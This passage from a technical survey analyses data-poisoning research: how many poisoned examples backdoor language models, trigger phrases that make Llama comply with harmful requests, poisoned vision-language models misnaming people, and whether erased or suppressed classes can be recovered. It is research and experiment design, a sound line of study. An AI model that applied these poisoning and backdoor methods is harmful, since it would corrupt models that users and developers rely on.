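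Koilakos and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule puts most of the poison late in training, where little clean data follows to dilute it. They warn that the threshold could be higher if the poison were spread evenly. It could also be lower, because a run with a constant 0.35% would deliver about 10,000 poisoned examples by the end. That is about three times as many as the model had received when the rising schedule reached 0.35%, assuming the schedule ended at 1%.

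There is separate evidence that the same rate has different effects at different times. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned language models and matching clean twins. They measured perplexity, a score of how poorly a model predicts text, on clean data. The relative increase caused by the poison was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

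where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. Both $C$ and $a$ drifted during training and with the size of the model. This is general damage rather than the loss of a class, but it shows that a curve measured at one point in training may not hold at another.

Surprisingly, the fitted power was not a whole number. A little poison should shift the model's parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Near the best fit to clean data, however, a small shift in any direction barely increases the loss, so the damage should grow with $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth training problems and suggest that rare but influential examples, together with limited training time, break the proof's assumptions.

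To separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of training time in the DNA experiment, researchers could train separate Evo 2 models at constant rates, such as 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.35%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 1%. Each model would train for the full 10,000 steps and be tested at several checkpoints. The 0.35% model should stay inactive throughout if activation depends on the rate, but activate late in the run if it depends on exposure or training time. The existing code has a mode for spacing the poison evenly. Each rate would also need several random seeds, since the published runs used one seed per model.

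The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it used a separate training set for each dose, all with 50,000 stretches of DNA.

### Share or count?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every language model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds per setting. The attack failed with 100 documents.

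The larger models trained on more text, so 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the largest. If the poisoned share of the training data determined success, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Across their fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly with $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. If that relationship held exactly, with natural logarithms, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the number needed by about a quarter.

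The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. Lowering GPT-3.5's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 increased the number from 20 to 90. In other tests, a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same training step.

Poisoning a dataset with 250 pictures won't necessarily suppress dogs in a model of any size, because the effect depends on how many correctly captioned dogs the dataset contains. A dataset with 20 times as many pictures will usually have about 20 times as many of them. Under the mixture rule, 250 mislabelled cats make half the "dogs" wrong if there are 250 real ones, but about 5% wrong if there are 5,000. The trigger phrase, by contrast, hardly ever appears in clean text, so almost no correct examples contradict the poison, however large the dataset is, and β is close to 100% in every run.

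One of the fine-tuning experiments looks closer to class suppression because the class it poisoned, harmful requests, also appeared in the clean data. The poison taught Llama 3.1 to comply with these requests when they contained a trigger. But Souly and colleagues always included as many clean harmful requests as poisoned ones, so poison made up half of the class at every dose. Only the amount of unrelated data varied independently of the dose. The experiment shows that unrelated data matters little, as the mixture rule predicts.

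For a class with many correct examples, the best evidence is still Nightshade's finding that the number of poisoned images needed grows with the number of clean images, at about 2% of that number. Other kinds of attack can also depend on the share of data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of training on human preferences, in which an attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

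The absolute number of poisoned examples also matters. In the experiment on false capitals, every added statement about a targeted country's capital was false, so β in the new data was 100% at both doses. Doubling the number of false statements from 500 to 1,000 still raised the failure rate from 55% to 100% in the two small models. Those models already knew the true capitals from earlier training, and it apparently took hundreds of repetitions to outweigh that.

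In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, which is not a generative model, by pairing particular images with descriptions of the wrong class. They held the poisoning rate fixed and varied the size of the dataset. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples and then levelled off, so success depended on more than the poisoning rate. In a separate test that varied the number of poisoned texts per image, success stopped rising at about 35.

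This supports the idea that a minimum number is needed, but it is weak evidence about whole classes. Each target was a single image, so there was little correct data to counteract the poison. If Yao and colleagues kept to their usual ten passes through the data, the larger datasets also meant longer training. They tested only 24 images, so their best success rate of 95.8% is 23 of 24, with a 95% interval of about 79% to nearly 100%.

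The results fit together if the poison has two jobs. It has to be numerous enough for the model to learn the wrong association at all, and numerous enough relative to the correct examples to outweigh them. The simplest version would be

$$m_{50} = a + bn,$$

where $n$ is the number of correct examples of the target class. Trigger experiments mainly measure $a$, because $n$ is close to zero. Nightshade's results suggest that $b$ is about 0.02 for carefully chosen pictures, while the mixture rule implies $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. No published experiment seems to have varied $m$ and $n$ independently over a wide enough range to test this.

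### When dilution makes the poison stronger

Clean data can sometimes help the attacker. In the experiment described earlier, Clarke and colleagues found that extra clean lists of numbers made a language model answer "Michael" in German. They also kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and fell back to 0% when everything was poisoned, a shape that none of the three standard curves has.

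A small classifier of handwritten digits showed a similar effect. The poison was 500 images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled "7". The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. After training, the classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

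The likely reason is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The wrong label could go with the patch or with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Clean digits of the same shapes without the patch rule out the second explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned behaviour is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a' + q\,n_c)}.$$

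Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and $a'$ and $c$ are constants. With the illustrative values $a' = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% with no clean examples and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples. But for a fixed dataset of 30,000 examples, the formula with perfect matching puts the peak at about 50% poison, while the observed peak is at 30%. Less closely matched clean data would move the predicted peak to a lower poisoning rate.

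The effect occurs only under strict conditions. When the researchers removed the names from the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The rate of German answers was also 0% when they replaced the clean lists of numbers with general instructions. With 100,000 clean examples, the Qwen model still needed about 500 poisoned ones to show the effect. When the share of poisoned examples was very low, adding more clean data weakened the effect.

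Ordinary class suppression has no trigger, so the result may not carry over. Correctly captioned pictures of dogs contradict pictures of cats captioned "dog" and should weaken the attack. Correctly captioned pictures of cats might strengthen it, by showing the model that the wrong pictures belong with the word "dog" and not with cats in general. Nobody appears to have tested this. If it is true, a larger dataset could help or hinder an attacker, depending on which classes the extra pictures show.

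### How to design a sweep

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in the dose. A sensible sweep starts with widely spaced doses, such as 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 poisoned examples, and then adds more where suppression rises fastest. In the fine-tuning experiment on Evo 2, activation rose from 11.8% at a dose of 5% to 76% at 10%, but the experiment included no doses in between. It included four doses from 20% to 100%, where activation changed by only eight points. Interpolation gives a half-maximal dose of about 7.8%, but the true value could be 6% or 9%.

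Each dose needs several training runs, with different random seeds and different choices of poison. Extra runs are most useful near the middle of the curve, where suppression changes by about $h/4$ for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the dose. If five runs at that point have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the half-maximal dose is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction when $h = 1$, and about 1.13 when $h = 4$.

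The experimenter must also choose whether to add poison to the clean examples or replace some of them with it. Adding 500 mislabelled cats to 1,000 correctly captioned dogs gives a β of 33%. Replacing 500 of the dogs gives a β of 50% and leaves half as many correct examples. Adding better models an attacker who posts new pictures, while replacing better models one who takes over existing web addresses. An experimenter who adds poison can also add harmless pictures to make every training set the same size.

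All the models should train for the same number of steps with the same learning-rate schedule. Testing at intermediate checkpoints is useful, but it doesn't replace separate runs at lower doses. Tian and Rizoiu offer a good template, in which the clean and poisoned training sets match row for row except that the target statements are true in one and false in the other. They also train a second clean model with a different seed. They subtract the disagreement between the two clean models from the disagreement between the clean and poisoned models, so they don't attribute random changes to the poison.

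To distinguish share from count, a sweep also has to vary the number of correct examples. A researcher could measure the half-maximal dose with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 correctly captioned dogs, keeping the rest of the dataset fixed in size. A hundredfold rise in that dose would mean that the share matters, while little change would mean that the count does. Separate runs could vary the number of correctly captioned cats.

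The most useful result is the dose for half-maximal suppression, at which the failure rate is halfway between the clean twin's rate and the plateau. In the captioning attack, the clean failure rate was 9% and the highest was 95%, so the halfway point is 52%. The failure rate was already above 52% at the lowest dose, 25 pictures per class, so the experiment shows only that the half-maximal dose is below 25 pictures per class.

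With enough doses, the experimenter can fit a curve and estimate the dose that produces half the maximum suppression. Resampling whole training runs and refitting the curve each time gives a range of estimates, and the middle 95% of them can be reported as an interval. Resampling images alone would make the interval far too narrow. An invented example of a result is "140 pictures (95% interval 95 to 210), or 12% of the pictures captioned 'dog' and 0.014% of the dataset". If suppression never reaches half of a plausible maximum, the highest dose tested is a lower limit for the estimate.

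## When does a poisoned model fail to recognise a class?

A model can fail to recognise dogs if its training data contains enough pictures of dogs captioned as something else, such as "cat". Attacks on a model's ability to draw dogs use the reverse mislabelling, such as pictures of cats captioned "dog". In theory, then, a model could lose one ability and keep the other. No published study appears to have tested both abilities for a suppressed class in a single model, but several have tested recognition alone.

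### How a generative model can recognise things

A diffusion model normally turns a caption into a picture, but it can also work out which caption best suits a picture. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) credits this method, the diffusion classifier, to Li and colleagues (2023). An experimenter adds noise to a photograph, has the network estimate that noise under each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

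$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the usual training loss, calculated for one picture $x$ under label $c$. If the model learned "dog" from pictures of dogs, that label should help it predict the noise added to a new picture of a dog.

This rule should still work when many pictures are mislabelled. With suitable weights on the noise levels, a low error means the picture has a high probability density under the label. Suppose a share β of the pictures captioned "dog" show cats. For a picture of a dog, the density under "dog" falls to $1-\beta$ times its old value, but the density under "cat" is still close to zero, so the rule still picks "dog". If β is 90%, a perfectly fitted model would draw cats for nine out of ten dog prompts but still recognise every dog.

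Vision-language models can name what a picture shows. A third option is to freeze a generative model's parameters and train a small classifier on its internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, 2025) did this with diffusion models, and Koilakos and colleagues did it with the DNA model Evo 2.

### Recall, confusion matrices and AUROC

Recall for dogs is the share of real dog pictures that the model labels "dog". If $M_{jk}$ is the number of test pictures of class $j$ that the model labels $k$, then

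$$\text{recall}_j = \frac{M_{jj}}{\sum_k M_{jk}}.$$

The full table of $M_{jk}$ is the confusion matrix, which also includes the wrong answers. If a model labels 20 of 100 dogs as dogs, 75 as cats and 5 as wolves, its recall for dogs is 20% and cat is clearly the replacement class.

Many classifiers produce a score instead of a label. AUROC is the probability that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half:

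$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

A value well below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, means that the classifier still makes the distinction but scores it the wrong way round. At 0.1, for example, reversing the order of the scores would give 0.9.

AUROC doesn't depend on where the experimenter sets the cut-off between "dog" and "not dog". If poison lowers every picture's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but recall at a fixed cut-off can fall to zero, so a study of suppression should report both.

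### How a rare class hides its own loss

Overall accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by each class's share $\pi_j$ of the test set:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_j \pi_j\,\text{recall}_j.$$

If accuracy on the other classes stays the same, losing class $t$ completely can lower overall accuracy by at most $\pi_t$, so the loss is harder to notice when the class is rare.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) illustrates this with an ordinary classifier that identifies vehicles from recordings of traffic. Cars make up 84.4% of about 9,600 recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training set. The model then classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the poisoning.

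The bound is simple arithmetic and holds for any classifier, but the experiment is less convincing. If the clean model had recognised the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, unless other classes improved, yet accuracy did not change. A model that always answers "car" would score 84.4%, so a model that scores 87.6% could still have poor recall on the rare classes.

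Relabelling more trucks makes little difference either. Relabelling 192 trucks gave the same 95.7% as relabelling 48, and the training set apparently contained only about 182 trucks. Dahme reports only that the share of trucks the clean model classified as cars was approximately zero. The most likely explanation is that the clean model already missed many trucks, in which case the poison did less damage than the headline figure suggests.

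Overall accuracy was equally uninformative in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studied poisoned versions of CLIP trained on millions of captioned pictures. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower overall accuracy. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, failing to recognise one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### A gene classifier with corrupted labels

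Koilakos and colleagues tested whether training a classifier with wrong labels for one region of the BRCA1 gene would make it fail only in that region. They used 3,644 single-letter variants whose effects an earlier laboratory study had measured. Of these, 823 stop the gene from working and 2,821 do not. For each variant, they ran a stretch of DNA through the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 with and without the change, and recorded the difference in the model's internal features. They then trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, to separate harmful variants from harmless ones.

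They flipped labels in the BRCT region, which contains 1,736 of the variants, and left all other labels correct. They scored the classifier against the true labels of variants held out of training.

| BRCT labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for BRCT variants | 0.849 | 0.826 | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.732 | 0.576 | 0.415 |

The attack needs a very high dose of wrong labels. With 40% of the region's labels wrong, AUROC falls by less than 0.06, and with 80% wrong, the classifier still does slightly better than chance. The classifier learns one rule for the whole gene, so the 1,908 correctly labelled variants outside the region partly offset the wrong ones. At the highest dose, 48% of all training labels are wrong.

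The classifier lost most of its ability to distinguish harmful variants from harmless ones and inverted the little that was left, so Koilakos and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that it learned the inverted distinction. A complete inversion would have given an AUROC of about 0.15, the mirror image of 0.849. The AUROC after the attack was 0.415, and reversing the scores would raise it only to 0.585. The individual predictions fit this reading. Before the attack, the predicted probabilities of harm clustered near 0 and near 1, but afterwards those for BRCT variants formed a single cluster around 0.3 to 0.4.

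The attack was fairly selective, lowering AUROC in another region, RING, only from 0.849 to 0.791. Koilakos and colleagues also tried the reverse, flipping all 795 RING labels and leaving the BRCT labels unchanged. AUROC fell to 0.649 for RING, still better than chance, and to 0.789 for BRCT. Each attack therefore lowered AUROC in the untargeted region by about 0.06, although the second flipped fewer than half as many labels.

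Evo 2 stayed frozen, so its features still separated the variants as well as before, and training a new classifier on the correct labels would restore the original AUROC. The experiment shows that a tool built on a generative model can fail on one class, but not that poison can make the generative model itself lose the class.

### Diffusion classifiers and marked pictures

To poison diffusion models, Pan and colleagues stamped a small square on CIFAR-10 pictures of classes other than deer, relabelled those pictures "deer", and trained the models on the altered dataset. They then used the models as diffusion classifiers and compared them with ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier. The attack succeeds in this test when the classifier labels a stamped picture of something else "deer".

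| Dataset-wide rate | ResNet-18 | Diffusion classifier | Diffusion classifier, largest 10% of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 62.4% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 100% | 97.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 100% | 98.6% | 45.7% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that diffusion classifiers resist poison better than ordinary classifiers. Without the filtering in the last column, this advantage is clear only at the 1% rate and almost disappears at 5% and 10%.

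The filtering works because the square affects only a small part of the picture. Suppose the test picture is a horse with a square. Under the label "horse", the model predicts the noise well on the animal but badly on the square, since it was never trained on a horse with a square under that label. Under "deer", it predicts the noise on the square well. A few very large errors can therefore determine which label is chosen, and discarding them makes the choice depend on the animal. The filter also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 94.7% to 90.9% at the 10% poisoning rate.

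A model that labels a stamped horse "deer" has a backdoor, but it may still recognise deer. Accuracy on unstamped pictures is better evidence of whether it does. Without the filter, this accuracy was 95.6% at the 1% rate and 94.7% at the 10% rate, even though almost half the training pictures labelled "deer" at the higher rate showed something else. Deer make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so unless other classes improved, recall for deer can have fallen by at most about nine percentage points between the two rates.

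The decision rule predicts this. With a similar β, Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing for more than half of the garbage-truck prompts. The two results come from different models and datasets, so they are only weak evidence that a poisoned model can fail to draw a class it still recognises.

### Vision-language models that name the wrong person

A poisoned vision-language model can fail to recognise a person even when the test picture is unmarked. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They took photographs of Biden, paired with text that correctly named him, and altered the pixels so that the model's picture encoder represented each photograph much like one of Trump, a technique called feature collision. From these examples, the model learned to answer "Biden" when its encoder produced Trump-like features.

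Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the poison mixed with 3,500 ordinary pictures and their descriptions. With 50 poisoned pictures, the model misidentified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new photographs of Trump. In a second test, also with 50 poisoned pictures, it mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Its scores on two general tests of questions about pictures hardly changed.

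The ordinary pictures probably included few of Trump or of engine warning lights, although the paper does not give a count. If so, the poison had to override what the model had learned earlier, but few correct examples in the fine-tuning data counteracted it.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacks a later stage, preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same question and learns to favour the better one. The poisoned examples look correct. One might show Biden, ask who the person is, and mark "Biden" as better than "Trump". The attack again changes the picture's pixels, this time so that training on the example pushes the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training it to call Trump "Biden". It does not try to make Biden's picture resemble Trump's. To calculate these changes, an attacker needs a copy of the model from before preference training, which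 is available for open-weight models.

The table gives the share of test pictures for which Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, gave the attacker's answer.

| Correct answer → attacker's answer | Poison | No poison | Random pixel changes | *Shadowcast*-style changes | *DPOison-VL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump → Biden | 2% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 79.8% |
| Red car → blue | 5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 66.5% |
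| Red traffic light → green | 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 98.0% |

The random changes are a control that rules out the text as the cause, because training the model to prefer "Biden" for pictures of Biden did almost nothing unless the pixels contained the right changes. Openly swapping the better and worse answers on pictures of the target succeeded 83.8%, 64.0% and 98.5% of the time, about as often as the disguised attack.

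The original experiment used a different model and kind of training, so the weak results for *Shadowcast*-style changes do not contradict it. They show that its success rate of over 95% does not necessarily hold for other models and training methods. A larger model is not always safer either. Jian and Yang found that an 8-billion-parameter version was harder to attack on traffic lights but easier to attack on car colours.

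The model still recognised the replacement class. It correctly named Biden in 86.0% of test pictures, compared with 88.5% without poison. Jian and Yang did not test other people or colours, so it is unclear whether the model also began to call other politicians "Biden".

Other recent attacks on vision-language models are backdoors. *CBV* (2026) hides the features of a trigger in correctly labelled pictures. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses triggers that are concepts occurring naturally in pictures, so nobody has to alter the picture when the model is used. This makes it closer to class suppression.

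### Do drawing and recognition fail together?

The mixture rule predicts that a poisoned model can still recognise the class. Suppose a training set has 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats with correct captions, and an attacker adds 1,000 mislabelled pictures. The table shows what would happen if a model fitted the data perfectly and no picture looked like both a dog and a cat.

| Poison | Prompts for a dog that produce a dog | Dogs that a captioning model calls "dog" | Dogs that a diffusion classifier recognises |
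|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cats captioned "dog" | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 dogs captioned "cat" | 100% | 50% | 100% |

A captioning model learns how often each name goes with each kind of picture, so the number of dogs with the wrong name matters. The diffusion classifier compares how well each label explains the picture, and "dog" explains dogs better in both cases. Real networks share most of their parameters between tasks and do not fit perfectly, so the poison could easily affect both abilities.

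An experimenter would settle this by training one model on clean data and an otherwise identical model on each kind of poison in the table, then testing whether each model still draws dogs and whether it still recognises them. If cats captioned "dog" spoil only the drawing and dogs captioned "cat" spoil only the recognition, the two abilities can fail separately. If either kind of poison spoils both, the two abilities probably rely on the same part of what the model has learned.

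The drawing test needs an independent judge, because a model that has learned to label cats as dogs might also label its own drawings of cats as dogs. Results from both tests need to be compared with the clean twin's, because even the clean twin may draw dogs better than it recognises them.

Unified models, which generate both text and pictures, are well suited to the test. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token by Token, Compromised* that some developers train these models on separate datasets for drawing and describing, while others use every captioned picture for both. In the second case, a single mislabelled picture gives the model a wrong example for both tasks, so the test should cover both training arrangements.

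Braun and colleagues come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned two unified models, Liquid and Janus-Pro, on 10,000 captioned pictures, 100 of them poisoned so that a trigger in the prompt would add a logo or symbol to the picture. They then measured general recognition with POPE, a benchmark that asks whether objects appear in a picture. In all six versions of the attack, Liquid scored 2.5 to 4.9 points lower than it did after fine-tuning on clean data. Janus-Pro's score rose by about one point. They suggest that this is because Liquid uses the same components for drawing and understanding, while Janus-Pro keeps the two more separate.

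Poison aimed only at image generation can therefore somewhat impair recognition in a model that uses the same parameters for both. But this attack is a backdoor that adds something to images, and POPE tests recognition of objects in general, so the result does not show how suppressing a class affects recognition of that class.

Other studies measure drawing and recognising in separate models. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) poisons a diffusion model so that it draws the wrong class with a magenta patch, then trains a classifier on the resulting pictures. Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNette. A classifier trained on data with 1% poison labelled 87.1% of stamped pictures as garbage trucks. The figure was only 0.65% for a classifier trained on pictures from a diffusion model that had learned from the same data, because most of the stamped pictures that the diffusion model drew for "garbage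 truck" did show garbage trucks. With 5% poison, the figures were 99.4% and 55.6%. The generator's pictures thus affect what the next model learns to recognise, but Pan and colleagues did not test whether the generator itself could still recognise a garbage truck.

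## Is the class gone, or only harder to reach?

A model that draws a cat for every dog prompt may still be able to draw dogs. The poison may have broken the link between the word "dog" and pictures that the model can still produce, or the model may have lost the ability to produce them. The attack success rate would be 100% in both cases, because it measures only what the model draws when the prompt names the class.

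The mixture rule suggests that poisoning usually breaks only the link between a class's name and its images. An attacker who adds cat pictures captioned "dog" leaves the real dog pictures in the training data, so the model still learns what dogs look like. The model is more likely to be unable to generate dogs at all if the attacker replaced most of the real dog pictures instead of adding to them.

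Poisoning studies rarely check whether the class is gone or only harder to reach. The best evidence comes from work on concept erasure, which aims to remove a class from a trained model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls the two outcomes avoidance and destruction. If the erased class is dogs, avoidance means the model is less likely to generate a dog when the prompt names one, but can still do so if guided to it another way. Destruction means the model is unlikely to generate a dog whatever the input.

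### Asking in other ways

The simplest test is to describe a dog without using the word "dog", as in "a loyal pet barking at the postman". If the model still generates dogs, only the name has stopped working. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that covers five erasure methods, includes indirect descriptions like this and found that they can bring back the supposedly erased class.

If no dogs appear, the result is harder to interpret. Poison also damages words with similar meanings, so the description may fail for the same reason as the name. (Nightshade's varied prompts don't help here, since they still named the target.)

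A stronger test searches for an input that still produces the class, using textual inversion, which learns a new word from a few photographs. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* applied this test to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after seven kinds of erasure, for ten objects and three painting styles. In another test, the original model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the requested class.

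| Erasure method | Erased class, plain prompt | Erased class, learned word | Erased class, picture begun by original model | Unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

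All seven methods appear to work on plain prompts. UCE, ESD-x and RECE change the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, and the class mostly returns when the prompt uses a learned word. It returns much less after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the class. But the model then successfully draws unrelated classes only 52% of the time, so some of the apparent suppression may be general damage.

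Even a return to 71% does not prove that the model had kept the class, because the photographs used to find the new word could have supplied the missing information. The test needs a control that runs the same search on a model trained without the class.

Changing the sampler is an easier check. The UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u models rarely drew the erased classes with the standard deterministic sampler, but the classes appeared in 13–21% of pictures when the models used ordinary samplers that add randomness during generation. This test gives the models no photographs of the class, so it is better evidence that they kept some ability to draw it.

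### Starting from a picture

Experimenters can also give the model a picture of part of a dog and see whether it completes the rest. If it does, the model may still encode what dogs look like, but the picture also supplies some of that information. The more it supplies, the weaker the evidence that the model has retained the class.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025, *M-ErasureBench*) erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three methods and measured the concept reproduction rate, the share of generated pictures in which an object detector finds the erased class. On plain prompts, the rate fell from 96% before erasure to 15–27% after. They then took a picture of the class, ran the erased model's denoising process backwards to find the noise that would lead to it, and generated from that noise with an empty prompt. The rate rose above 92% for all three methods.

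A model can roughly retrace its own steps even if it has no representation of what the picture shows, so this result does not prove that erasure failed. Weng and colleagues note that the recovered noise preserves information about the class, and the main experiments do not include a model trained without that class.

The rate was lower when the prompt named the class than when the prompt was empty, though still above 50%. Naming the class seems to push the model away from it, as one would expect from avoidance.

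Inpainting, in which the model fills in a masked part of a picture, has a similar problem. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, the classifier found the class in 62–69% of the completed pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with 78% for the original model. But the classifier was run on the whole picture, so it could recognise a dog from the half that had not been masked.

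### Looking inside the model

A third approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it generates a picture. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the original and erased models matching prompts, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog, and looked for features whose response to the erased class had weakened. They then added the original model's response on about 30 of these features to the erased model's activations and checked whether the class came back.

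They tried this with six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough pictures to run the test. They counted a class as returned if the success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen features, which happened in 40 of the 67. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, but painting styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39.

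Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they made certain choices after seeing some of the test results. For cats erased with UCE, the original success rate was 76%. In a test on new pictures with the method fixed in advance, there were 7 successes in 48 (about 15%), compared with none for random features. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than it first appeared. On the newer FLUX model, a small test with one dog breed gave 11 successes in 48, compared with 8 for random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

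The added features come from the original model, so they too may supply the missing content. They could even produce the class when the prompt did not ask for it. The test shows that the erased model can still use information about cats, but not how much of that information it has kept. Some successes were only partial, such as cat fur without a cat.

For a poisoned model, the clean twin could be used in place of the original. This should work best if the poison arrived in an update to an existing model, because the poisoned and clean versions would still have similar features. Two models trained from scratch may represent dogs quite differently, so one model's features could be meaningless in the other.

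### How quickly the class comes back

The most useful test is to train the model on a little clean data and see how fast it relearns the class. A model that has kept most of what it knew about dogs should need fewer pictures than one that never saw a dog. Relearning speed can be expressed as the ratio

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{suppressed}}}{n_{\text{never}}},$$

where $n_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the number of clean pictures the suppressed model needs to reach a chosen score, and $n_{\text{never}}$ is the number needed by an otherwise identical model trained without the class. An $R$ close to 0 means that the class was still mostly there. An $R$ of about 1 means that the suppressed model had no head start.

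The figures below are invented. Each entry is the percentage of dog prompts that produce a dog after training on a given number of correctly captioned dog images.

| Model (invented data) | 0 pictures | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model A | 5 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Poisoned model B | 5 | 24 | 45 | 66 | 80 |
| Never saw a dog | 2 | 23 | 44 | 65 | 80 |

Both poisoned models have an attack success rate of 95%. Model A reaches 80% after 50 pictures, so its $R$ is 50/400, or about 0.13. This low value means it had mainly lost the connection between the word and the pictures. Model B needs 400 pictures, so its $R$ is 1. The bottom row provides the 400-picture baseline needed to judge whether 50 is fast.

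Poisoning complicates the measurement because the model also has to unlearn the wrong meaning of "dog". It might still draw dogs well but relearn the word slowly. An experimenter can separate the two by captioning the clean pictures with a made-up word in all the models. If the poisoned model learns dogs quickly under the new word but slowly under the old one, it kept the ability to draw them, and the old word's wrong meaning is slowing it down. This may be what happened with Nightshade, whose effect largely persisted through further clean training, but nobody seems to have run the comparison.

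Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, show that erased classes can return quickly. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ESD method, which reduced the share of correct pictures from 74.9% to 0.5%. About 200 steps of training designed to reverse the erasure brought it back to 76.7%. After erasure with another method, UCE, the same training raised the share from 11.2% to 48.8%. Recovering one object took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

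Liu and Zhang conclude that the classes had been dormant. This is likely but not certain, because they had no comparison model that had never seen those classes. Their other technique, training on a few example pictures, sometimes produced higher scores than the original model's. For painting styles erased with ESD, the images' average similarity to a description of the style rose to 0.67, three times the original model's 0.22. The model had probably learned a lot from the examples, so this result is weak evidence of what it had retained.

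Glarou and Jaggi (2026) include the missing comparison in *DETER*, though for language models and medical text. They filtered most medical documents out of the training data, then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match one trained on all the data. They divided this count by the count for filtering alone, giving a ratio similar to the $R$ defined above. Some medical content got through the filter, so the filtered models only approximate models that never saw medical text.

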